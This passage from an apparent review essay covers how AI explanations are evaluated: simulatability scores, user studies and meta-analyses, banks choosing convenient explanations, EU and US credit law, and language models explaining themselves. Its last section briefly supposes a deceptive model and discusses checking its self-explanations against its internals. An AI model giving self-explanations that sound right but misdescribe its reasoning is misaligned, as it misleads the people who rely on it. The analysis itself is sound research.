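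They tested five methods on movie reviews and income data, with over 2,100 responses from students. LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data. Explanations that compared the input with a typical case raised it by 10 points when participants predicted the effect of changing an input. These were the only statistically significant improvements in 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce one on average. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped.

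Raw gains are hard to compare when some models are easier to predict than others. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An improvement from 70% to 76% scores 0.2, because the explanation removed a fifth of the errors.

Success at predicting a model's output can have little to do with the quality of the explanation. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) identifies two causes: the predictor may be able to guess from the input alone, or the explanation may simply restate the output. Both problems get worse when researchers save money by using language models as predictors. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used equal numbers of cases that the classifier got right and wrong, so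 always giving the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model scored over 70% without seeing any explanations or any of the classifier's predictions, so it must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. When the researchers hid the class names, the highest-scoring explanation just revealed which name belonged to which class.

The score also depends on who is predicting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own behavior and found that the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

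Even a fair prediction test can miss differences that matter for a decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgment of whether they were high in fat. The explanations were either similar meals or a list of ingredients. Participants who predicted the AI's judgment were right 64% of the time with either kind. Other participants judged the meals themselves. When the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredients. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly in either experiment, so the prediction test missed only the difference in catching errors, though catching errors may be a doctor's or loan officer's main reason to want an explanation.

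### Measuring understanding directly

Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, try to measure the change in the recipient's understanding. They define understanding of a phenomenon p as a product of five factors:

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Self-report | 1 if the recipient claims to understand p, otherwise 0 |
| Compression | how concisely the recipient's mind stores what it knows about p |
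| Integration | how far that knowledge overlaps with knowledge of other things |
| Utilization | performance on tests that require both p and the recipient's background knowledge |
| Information | the share of a complete description of p that the recipient has |

The effectiveness of an explanation is the recipient's understanding afterwards minus their understanding before, a number between −1 and 1. In an "explanation game", the explainer and the recipient cooperate to maximise this effectiveness over a fixed number of steps.

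This measure averages over all suitable tests, with more weight on simpler ones, so unlike the decision framework, it doesn't need a utility function for one task. But the tests the recipient will face may not be the simple ones. The loan applicant might score well on many easy questions about the model and still not know whether a higher income would help her.

Multiplying the factors can also make a good explanation appear harmful. If someone wrongly thinks they understand a model well, a good explanation may make them realize that they don't. Their self-report then drops to 0, and so does their measured understanding, even if they now know more.

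Nobody can calculate the measure, because it relies on the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and that length is uncomputable. Cope and McBurney acknowledge this, as well as the possibility that their set of tests is wrong and that real explainers may not cooperate. Their proposal is best read as a list of what understanding might involve.

### Purposes that nobody can write down

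The decision framework requires a utility function, but explanations are often most useful when nobody can supply one. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations because the problem is not fully specified. If a hospital could list everything it wanted from a model, it could test for those things directly.

The model of pneumonia deaths that rated asthma patients as low-risk shows the difficulty. If the hospital had defined utility as correctly predicting the recorded deaths, an ideal reasoner would also have rated asthma patients as low-risk, because in the records they were. An explanation that exposed the pattern would have had no value by this measure, although it could have prevented the hospital from sending vulnerable patients home.

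Guo, Ustun and Hullman offer a partial remedy when the states are clear but the utilities are not. In the scan example, the theoretical value is 0.15 at ε = 0.4, 0.05 at ε = 0.6, and 0 at ε = 0.8, where even a shadow wouldn't justify a biopsy. They propose reporting the lowest value over all such thresholds. Taken literally, this minimum is always zero, because at a threshold of 0 no information can change the decision. Their method works better for comparisons. For a yes-or-no state, an explanation that does at least as well as another at every threshold does at least as well for every utility function. Often, though, each explanation will be better at some thresholds. The method also can't help with a danger that nobody had thought to include among the states, like the one in the pneumonia model.

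Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest using automatic measures only after checking that they predict how well people perform a particular task. That would guard against the mismatch in the meal experiment, but it still requires a specific task. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge insights by the concrete decisions they make possible, without dismissing exploratory work. By this standard, the discovery about asthma counts if it changes how the hospital treats patients, even though nobody had listed it in advance. But the hospital can apply the standard only after the discovery, so it is little help in choosing an explanation tool.

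## Do explanations help people in experiments?

Researchers can give an explanation to some people but not others and compare the two groups. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), such user studies typically measure how well people perform a task, whether they know when to trust the model, or how well they say they understand it, and the results are often inconsistent.

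### Better decisions

The best-known summary of the evidence on decisions is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled the results of 106 experiments, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. It found no significant effect of explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe it as covering 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes, and an experiment that tested several conditions or used several measures could contribute more than one.

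Each effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The table gives the averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Effect sizes | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
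| No explanation | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

AI helped people by about the same amount with and without explanations. In both cases, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to put less emphasis on explanations. That is reasonable advice for anyone who expects explanations to improve decisions in general. It is less well supported for any particular explanation, because the two rows cover different tasks and AI systems, and the first row averages over every kind of explanation, some of which could have helped while others did harm. The intervals are also consistent with a small average effect in either direction.

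In a much larger successor from October 2026, by contrast, people gained more from generative AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and code experiments with generative AI, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

This association doesn't show that the explanations caused the gain. The analysis was exploratory, tested one characteristic of the experiments at a time, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also have used better AI systems or easier tasks. The gain is measured against people working alone, so if the AI is better at the task than the person, anything that persuades the person to copy it will increase the gain, whether or not they understand the explanation. Explanations from generative models are also usually text that the models generate,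 so the finding is weak evidence about SHAP scores or counterfactuals.

### A chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people no chance to learn how to use the AI. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

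Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the effect sizes by whether people received feedback on the right answers. When people received both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together did better than either alone, with a *g* of 0.30 (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). When they received explanations without feedback, the combination did worse, with a *g* of −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations.

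The idea behind this is plausible, because a person who never learns which predictions were wrong can't learn what explanations of wrong predictions look like. But the positive figure rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. No experiment in the collection compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. The two papers also report different numbers of effect sizes involving explanations, 172 in the reanalysis and 142 in the original table.

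If the result holds up, it will help some recipients more than others. Someone who prices houses soon sees what they sell for, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants she rejected would have repaid.

### Understanding the model

Two studies from 2023 looked at what people take away from an explanation. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues tested 46 people with a background in data science or machine learning, 22 with SHAP and 24 with LIME. The model sorted Boston apartments into three price classes. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 because participants in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about things like crime rates.

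Participants studied three apartments with explanations of the model's predictions, then answered questions about how the features affected the predictions for two new apartments. They earned 2 points for each correct answer and lost 1 for each wrong one. With SHAP, the average score was 8.18 for an apartment that the model classified confidently and 5.55 for one near the decision boundary, where the model was close to choosing another class. With LIME, the scores were 5.42 and 6.0, which did not differ significantly.

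The drop for SHAP is a concern because people have most reason to check borderline predictions. The charts may be part of the cause. SHAP's software rescaled them for each apartment, so a feature with a tiny score could still get a long bar, and participants complained that this misled them. But the comparison involved only one apartment of each type, so another difference between the two apartments could explain the drop.

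The same participants later saw explanations of misclassified apartments and of counterfactual examples. The number who correctly answered the final question about what the model would predict rose from 11 to 27. Some of this improvement could have come from practice, since the questions and the test apartments were the same as before.

In the other study, people drew conclusions that the explanations didn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed four kinds of explanation for simple models that predict disease to 200 people, most of whom had no technical background. For each kind, participants judged two statements. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first but not the second, so the right answer to the second was "cannot infer".

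For example, a feature importance chart showed how much a diabetes model relied on each measurement overall, but not whether high values raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants then had to judge the claim that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would raise that risk.

| Explanation | Correct about what it stated | Correct about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the model's outputs for two features | 85% | about 24% |
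| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The complete model | 50% | about 27% |

The correct answer to four of the eight questions was "cannot infer", but participants chose it less than twice on average. Those who understood more of what the explanations stated were no better at noticing what the explanations left open. When the explanation was feature importance or the complete model, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than people who correctly declined to. The approximate figures follow from the regression coefficients in the paper.

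Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misinterpret, but they tested only four kinds of explanation, with one pair of questions for each, which is too few to establish a general rule. They do establish the more basic point that most participants read too much into the explanations, even though the explanations were accurate and the models were simple. Many treated an importance score as a forecast of what happens when the feature changes. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems are a warning against this mistake.

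### Giving people a range instead of a single example

A counterfactual explanation usually describes a single changed input. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested whether a range works better. They recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to estimate house prices with a model's help. The data was synthetic but based on the Dutch housing market.

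The paper calls the design within-subjects, but each participant was in only one of four groups, chosen at random:

- **No explanation**, only the model's predicted price.
- **Feature importance**, in the form of SHAP scores.
- **A single counterfactual**, describing a similar house that the model would value at 50,000 less.
- **An interval counterfactual**, giving a range for each feature within which the model would value the house that much lower. Each range covered a tenth of the feature's scale.

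Everyone went through the same stages. The last column compares the interval group with the group that received no explanation.

| Stage | What participants saw | Task | Effect of intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 houses) | house, prediction and explanation | estimate the true price | smaller errors, by 0.16 on a standardized scale (p < 0.05) |
| 2 (20 houses) | house only | estimate the true price and the model's prediction | no significant difference on either |
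| 3 (30 houses) | house only, with 3 of its 10 features hidden half the time | let the model estimate the price, or do it themselves | chose the model more often (p < 0.01), but only when no features were hidden |

Participants learned the true price after each house in the first two stages. In stage 2 they also saw the model's prediction and its explanation after answering. They got no feedback in stage 3, but better estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

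In stage 3, intervals multiplied the odds of choosing the model by about 54, after adjusting for differences between individuals. The effect may be this large partly because some participants chose the model almost always or almost never. Men made larger errors than women and relied on the model less, and Röber and colleagues could not explain why from the background information they had collected.

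In stage 1, the estimated improvement over no explanation was 0.10 for SHAP, 0.12 for single counterfactuals and 0.16 for intervals. Only the improvement for intervals was statistically significant. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not, so the data don't support the paper's conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations.

It's also doubtful that stage 1 measured understanding. The prediction was on the screen, so participants could have improved their estimates just by staying closer to it. In stage 2, which tested understanding more directly, participants had to say what the model would predict for a new house, and none of the explanations helped significantly.

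### Would a proved guarantee help?

The experiment gives modest support to methods that tell people a range over which an outcome holds, such as those of Ignatiev and colleagues and Rocha Filho and colleagues. But it didn't test whether a proved guarantee makes a difference, because no group received similar ranges that had exceptions. Its ranges also described when the price would be 50,000 lower, whereas an abductive explanation describes what would keep the prediction unchanged. A direct test could give one group proved ranges and another group ranges estimated from samples, then count how often each group draws a false conclusion.

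We found no experiments that gave people abductive explanations, though some may exist. The closest is *Beyond Attribution* (2024), which tested anchor-style rules. Participants saw a photograph, an image classifier's prediction, and either a rule or a list of scores for the concepts in the image. As in the original study of anchors, they then predicted the model's output for new inputs and could decline to answer. With rules, people answered 3.0% more often than with scores, and were right 8.1% more often when they answered. With counterfactuals, the increases over scores were 6.8% and 14.2%.

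These results favor explanations that state a condition, at least when the task is to predict the model's output. But anchors can have exceptions, so this experiment did not test explanations that are guaranteed to hold either.

Earlier findings suggest that length is one difficulty for abductive explanations, which are often long even for small neural networks. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed participants down and left them less satisfied.

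The other difficulty is over-generalization. Suppose a bank proves that an applicant's low income and missed payment together guarantee her rejection. She might conclude that a higher income would get her the loan. That doesn't follow, because the missed payment and a large existing debt might also guarantee a rejection. The proof shows that the bank's statement has no exceptions, but she can still draw a false conclusion from it. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study made this kind of mistake most of the time.

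### Relying on the model only when it is right

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much its users trusted it. Whether this trust is a good thing depends on whether the predictions people trust are correct.

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. With one explanation, a doctor accepts every prediction and gets 80 cases right. With another, she accepts all 80 correct predictions and 10 of the wrong ones but corrects the other 10, so she gets 90 right. She relies on the model less with the second explanation but makes better decisions. Accepting wrong predictions is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct ones is called under-reliance.

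The 2024 meta-analysis suggests that people find it hard to tell the two kinds of prediction apart when the AI is better than they are. In experiments where the AI was better, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which participants saw an AI's prediction and, in some conditions, a description of how accurate the AI was on similar cases.

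| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations could be most helpful to people who are weak at the task, but those people are also the least able to see when an explanation makes no sense.

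Few of the other results distinguish justified from unjustified reliance. In Röber and colleagues' experiment, participants' own estimates tended to be worse than the model's, so relying on it more was sensible on average. But the researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy, and they acknowledge that the study can't show whether the extra trust was warranted. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with photographs of meals separately examined cases where the AI was wrong, and found that the kind of explanation made a large difference in those cases. Explanations can also make a model's performance harder to judge, as meaningless ones did in another study of 60 people, described in the same review as the study on length.

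### Can the recipient be the judge?

Under a purely recipient-based standard, an explanation is good if it works for the person who receives it. The experiments show that "works" could mean several things, and that an explanation can work in one sense but not in another.

An explanation may leave people satisfied and feeling that they understand. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, compared this feeling with actual understanding. They showed 94 members of the public and 69 medical students explanations of a tool that estimates cancer risk. Some explanations were SHAP charts. Others used Occlusion-1, a simpler method that gives the change in estimated risk if one feature took a healthy baseline value and the rest stayed the same. The Occlusion-1 explanations were either charts or sentences.

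On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding at 6.55 for the sentences and 5.62 for the SHAP charts. The students' ratings were 6.73 and 6.18, and both differences were significant. But when participants chose the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, they did no better with one method than the other. Only the students did reliably better than guessing, and only with Occlusion-1. Most participants could still name the feature with the largest effect, so they could read the explanation without knowing what its numbers measured.

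Jalali and colleagues found a similar mismatch. They asked 20 participants which of the two apartments had been harder, and 15 chose the one the model had classified confidently. None of the 15 had answered the questions about the other apartment correctly.

An explanation could also be judged by whether the recipient understands what it states. This is a better standard, but Xuan and colleagues' participants often met it and still formed false beliefs about the model.

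Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, the picture of the world they already use to understand and predict things. They also warn that a doctor may follow bad advice simply because the explanation doesn't conflict with what she believes, in which case the fit contributes to her mistake. They avoid calling such an explanation good by also requiring it to be faithful to the machine learning model, a condition that doesn't depend on the recipient.

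These results don't rule out a recipient-based standard that counts only correct beliefs and better decisions. Harding and colleagues' account does this for decisions, because it scores the listener's choice by what is true. But recipients can't tell by themselves whether an explanation meets such a standard. The people who over-interpreted a feature importance chart were more confident than those who recognized its limits, so asking both groups how well they understood it would have favored the group that over-interpreted it.

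## What should count as an explanation when explainer and recipient have opposed interests?

A rejected loan applicant who can't tell whether the bank's explanation is misleading depends on the bank, which would prefer that she didn't challenge its decision. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call a setting adversarial when the parties have opposing interests like these. In a cooperative setting, such as a developer debugging a model, everyone wants the most useful explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can work well in cooperative settings but not in adversarial ones, even if the bank never says anything false.

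### What the bank can choose

The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the data it compares the applicant with, and the model itself. In the two-feature example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changed the score of x1 from 1/2 to −1/2. The choice of comparison data can also hide a feature's influence completely. If the bank compares a woman only with other women, marginal SHAP gives her sex a score of 0, however the model uses it.

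Counterfactuals give the explainer just as much choice. On a public German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. When they compared two kinds of model on this data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. A recipient may therefore be unable to tell from an explanation whether the model has learned anything.

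Earlier research has shown that a provider can also manipulate explanations deliberately, but a bank with this many options may not need to.

Logical explanations have to be true, but the bank can still choose which true explanation to give. Suppose the applicant has a low income and lives in a district that the model treats as risky. The table shows two rules the model might use.

| The model rejects people with | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
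|---|---|---|
| a low income or a risky district | {income}, {district} | {income, district} |
| a low income and a risky district | {income, district} | {income}, {district} |

Under the first rule, the bank can prove that the applicant's low income guarantees the rejection. Under the second, it can truthfully say that a higher income would have got her the loan. She doesn't learn in either case that her district counted against her, which might have been her best ground for a complaint. A duty to name every relevant feature would prevent this under both rules, though the list could be long for a large model.

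People often trust human experts who explain themselves repeatedly, because an expert caught giving a false explanation loses credibility. Bordt and colleagues point out that this incentive to be truthful is missing when the exchange happens only once, as with a rejection letter.

### Why outsiders struggle to check

One applicant can't check much with one letter, but a consumer group could collect thousands. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many it would need. They treat a local explanation as a region R around the applicant and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f inside it. An anchor fits this description, with a rule that predicts the same outcome throughout R. The explanation's error is

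Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R ]

where x′ is another applicant drawn at random. The auditor chooses an acceptable error γ and tries to estimate the share of explanations that exceed it, using only a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations.

The obstacle is the size of the regions. Let λ be the probability that a random applicant falls in the smallest one. There is an auditing method that needs at most about

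1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where ε₁ is the tolerated relative error in the threshold and ε₂ the tolerated error in the estimated share. In the worst case, no method can do much better than 1/λ. If each region covers 1% of applicants, a group with 10,000 letters will find about 100 people in each. If a region covers one applicant in a million, there is a 99% chance that it contains nobody else from the sample, so the bank could say almost anything about it.

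Regions can easily be this small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that covers a ball around the point must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or cover at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, 3^(1−d) is less than a billionth.

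The lower bound concerns the hardest models and explanations, so a particular bank's letters might be easier to audit. SHAP falls outside the framework because its scores don't come with a region or a rule, so an auditor can't check them this way. A bank can also pass the audit without being candid. For example, the explanation "Her low income guarantees the rejection" has zero error under the first rule in the table, even though it conceals the role of her district.

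An auditor can do much better if they can run the model on inputs of their own choosing. About 740 realistic inputs drawn at random from a region are enough to estimate the error there to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing needs a third party with more access to the model.

Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly for problems such as discrimination. This is good advice for a regulator with a clear question, but it helps the applicant less, who can't query the model and needs to know what to complain about.

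### What it takes to overturn a decision

Even an honest explanation may not help a rejected loan applicant overturn the decision. A counterfactual gives her little evidence that her rejection was a mistake, and Freiesleben and colleagues prove that LIME and anchors do no better. LIME might show that requesting a larger loan raises her chance of approval, which contradicts common sense, or an anchor might cite a reason that seems too weak to justify rejecting her. Even when common sense is right and the explanation is accurate enough, such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error on some input similar to hers. Most models make such errors, so this is no reason to reverse her rejection.

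The three kinds of evidence they recommend instead bear directly on her own case.

Suppose the bank could have used any of 100 equally good models, of which 70 reject the applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever decision her true feature values warrant, at least 30 of the models get it wrong, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. This is a good reason for a human to review her case, but a weaker reason for reversing the decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. If she should be rejected, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that approve her, and the bank's model, which rejected her, is correct.

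If a rejected loan applicant proves that a missed payment in her file belongs to somebody else, and the model approves her without it, the bank can't defend the rejection without doubting its own model. To make this argument, she needs to see the data the bank used and test a limited number of corrected inputs.

The applicant may have a signed contract for a better job, and the model may have no feature for it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for ideal models, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the bank has no model that includes her contract, so she has to persuade a person.

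None of this evidence is an explanation of the usual kind. Huang and Grote similarly argue that knowing how uncertain the model's prediction was can help an applicant contest a decision, even though it doesn't explain the decision.

The proposal still assumes the bank will keep to its own principles. A bank that wanted to avoid reversals could pick 100 models that all reject her, so Freiesleben and colleagues want the models sampled at random and without regard to her data. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

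### What European data protection law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, even though the assessment had found that she could not afford the contract.

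The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court held that this is a right to an explanation, and that its main purpose in such cases is to let people express their views and contest the decision. The judgment deals with four practical questions:

- **Intelligibility.** The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The complexity of the system is no excuse.
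- **Formulas.** Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- **Different data.** A national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says only that this could be appropriate, so counterfactuals are an option and not a requirement.
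- **Trade secrets.** A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria's did.

To let CK check the calculation, an expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted her to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and other people's scores from the months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposal. Instead, it pointed to her separate right to see the data held about her, including the credit profile itself, and required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the actual result.

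The case suggests that explanations can be useful for putting the company on record, a use that Bordt and colleagues underrate. Dun & Bradstreet's account was no help in understanding the refusal, but it contradicted the refusal and so gave CK and the Austrian court something to challenge.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to all three kinds of evidence. The Court's judgment clearly supports access to one's own data. The Court has not confirmed a right to information about disagreement between models or a right to run the model on other inputs, and both require a more ambitious reading of the GDPR.

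### The AI Act and US credit notices

The right in CK's case covers only fully automated decisions, although the Court has interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scoring. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on the output of a high-risk system, a category that includes most systems for assessing creditworthiness. It gives people significantly affected by such a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

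Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation moved the main deadline for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes only bought time. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether the extension covers it.

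In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long entitled rejected credit applicants to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must give the principal reasons and can't merely say that the applicant's score was too low. But according to the official commentary, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give a reason as brief as "length of residence".

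The commentary also lets the lender choose a baseline. It may select the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just qualified. Suppose a scoring system gives her 20 points for income and 25 for payment history:

| Compared with | Average for income | Average for payment history | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
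| all applicants | 30 | 45 | payment history |
| applicants who only just qualified | 40 | 35 | income |

Both answers comply with the rule, but they would send her off to fix different things.

### Four tests for each kind of explanation

These laws are meant to help the recipient understand the decision, and the GDPR is also meant to enable her to contest it. She will usually also want to verify the explanation and act on it.

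| The bank sends | Can she understand it? | Can she act on it? | Can she verify it? | Can she contest with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | she can see which feature ranks first, but may misread the numbers | not reliably, since a score doesn't predict the effect of a change | only with access to the model and the reference data | only if they reveal that the model used something it shouldn't have |
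| an abductive explanation | yes, if it is short | partly: she must change at least one listed feature, but that may not be enough | she can refute it with one counterexample, but needs the model to confirm it | yes, if a listed value is wrong and correcting it changes the decision |
| a counterfactual | usually | yes, if she can change the feature and the rest of her file stays the same | yes, if someone will run the model on the changed input | rarely, unless it happens to mention a wrong value |
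| a reason chosen to suit her | yes | yes, if the bank chose it in her interest | not the choice of reason | only if the bank is willing to reveal a weakness |

SHAP scores suit the US duty best, because a lender can turn the lowest scores into a list of reasons. Counterfactuals match the Court's suggestion about different data. Abductive explanations partly fit the phrase "actually applied", because they are proved from the model itself, while LIME describes a simpler substitute. But abductive explanations don't reveal how the model computed its output, as the example of the man on birth control pills showed.

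The communicative account assumes a cooperative speaker, and the last row covers the case where that assumption fails. A bank that understands what an applicant needs to hear can use that knowledge to decide what to leave out.

### Would a checked explanation be enough?

One response is to combine a proof an expert can check with a sentence the applicant can use. The bank might write, "With the rest of your file unchanged, the model would approve you at any income from £45,000 to £60,000." An independent body with access to the model would check the proof and confirm that it concerns the model the bank actually uses, so the bank could not invent an explanation. To keep the bank from picking the most convenient true explanation, a regulator would decide which facts the letter must include, such as every relevant feature and a change within the applicant's control.

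The Court's judgment leaves room for such a division of labor. The Court considers a formula unsuitable as an explanation for CK, but it requires companies to show protected information to an authority or a court, which could have experts examine it. However, the Court provided this route for deciding what to disclose, not for auditing models.

The opposing view is that no post-hoc explanation is enough. Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society is unwilling to give the bank any discretion, it should forbid black-box models for such decisions and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. Günther and colleagues offer theoretical support for this view. They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple, and they have proved one version for tabular data. If the conjecture holds more generally, a bank that can offer strong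 guarantees about every applicant must already have a fairly simple model, and might as well publish it.

A simple published model would let the applicant, or someone helping her, check the result without trusting the bank's summary. But Bordt and colleagues acknowledge they know of no research on how interpretable models hold up in adversarial settings. Publication would also reveal the bank's trade secrets, and under the Court's ruling a published formula would still need a plain explanation.

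The combined approach is better for an applicant who accepts the decision and wants a different one next time. It tells her what would change the result, and she can hold the bank to it. It isn't enough for an applicant who believes the bank is wrong about her, because a proof about the model can't show that a missed payment belongs to someone else or that she is about to start a better job. She needs her data, a way to test corrections, and a person with the authority to change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this could be expensive and expose proprietary information, but they question whether a lender that can't support a challenge should automate the decision at all.

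## How should a language model's explanation of itself be judged?

A language model, a neural network that has learned to produce text, can act as the speaker in the communicative account because people can question it. If a language model rejected a loan application, the applicant can ask it why, tell it that she didn't understand the answer, and ask whether a higher income would have helped. She can't do this with a list of SHAP scores. The model can also pick up from the conversation what she already knows, which Harding and colleagues' helpful speaker depends on and ordinary explanation software never receives.

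A language model generates an explanation of its own answer, called a *self-explanation*, the same way it generates any other text. Nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer, so an accurate report and a justification that merely sounds right can read exactly the same.

### Explanation as a conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues for *agentic interpretability*, in which a model actively helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation. The model builds up a picture of what the person knows and uses it to decide what to explain next, and the person comes to understand the model better. *Inspective* methods, by contrast, examine the model's internal parts.

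One hypothetical example is a chess tutor that might discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then set puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone. In another, researchers question a model while switching off parts of its network, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during an operation. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with the evidence from inside its network.

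Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation can miss important behavior, so it is a poor way to get a complete explanation. It also relies on a cooperative model, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes cases where the model might be deceptive. This limits the proposal to roughly the settings that Bordt and colleagues call cooperative. The method is also hard to evaluate because the person's replies are part of it, so researchers can't hold the explanation fixed while they vary the person. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether people can predict the model's responses afterwards or improve the model, using language models in place of people in early trials.

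Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that the explanation depends on how the conversation goes, which makes it hard to reproduce a result or compare two methods. For example, two applicants with identical files could be given different reasons for the same rejection. Kim and colleagues had suggested asking the model for a written summary at the end that other people can check. That helps, but a different conversation could still end in a different summary.

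Follow-up questions don't solve the problem of faithfulness either, because the answers come from the same model that gave the original explanation. Kim and colleagues themselves say models have little insight into why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers who can't state the rules of their own grammar.

### Two tests that can disagree

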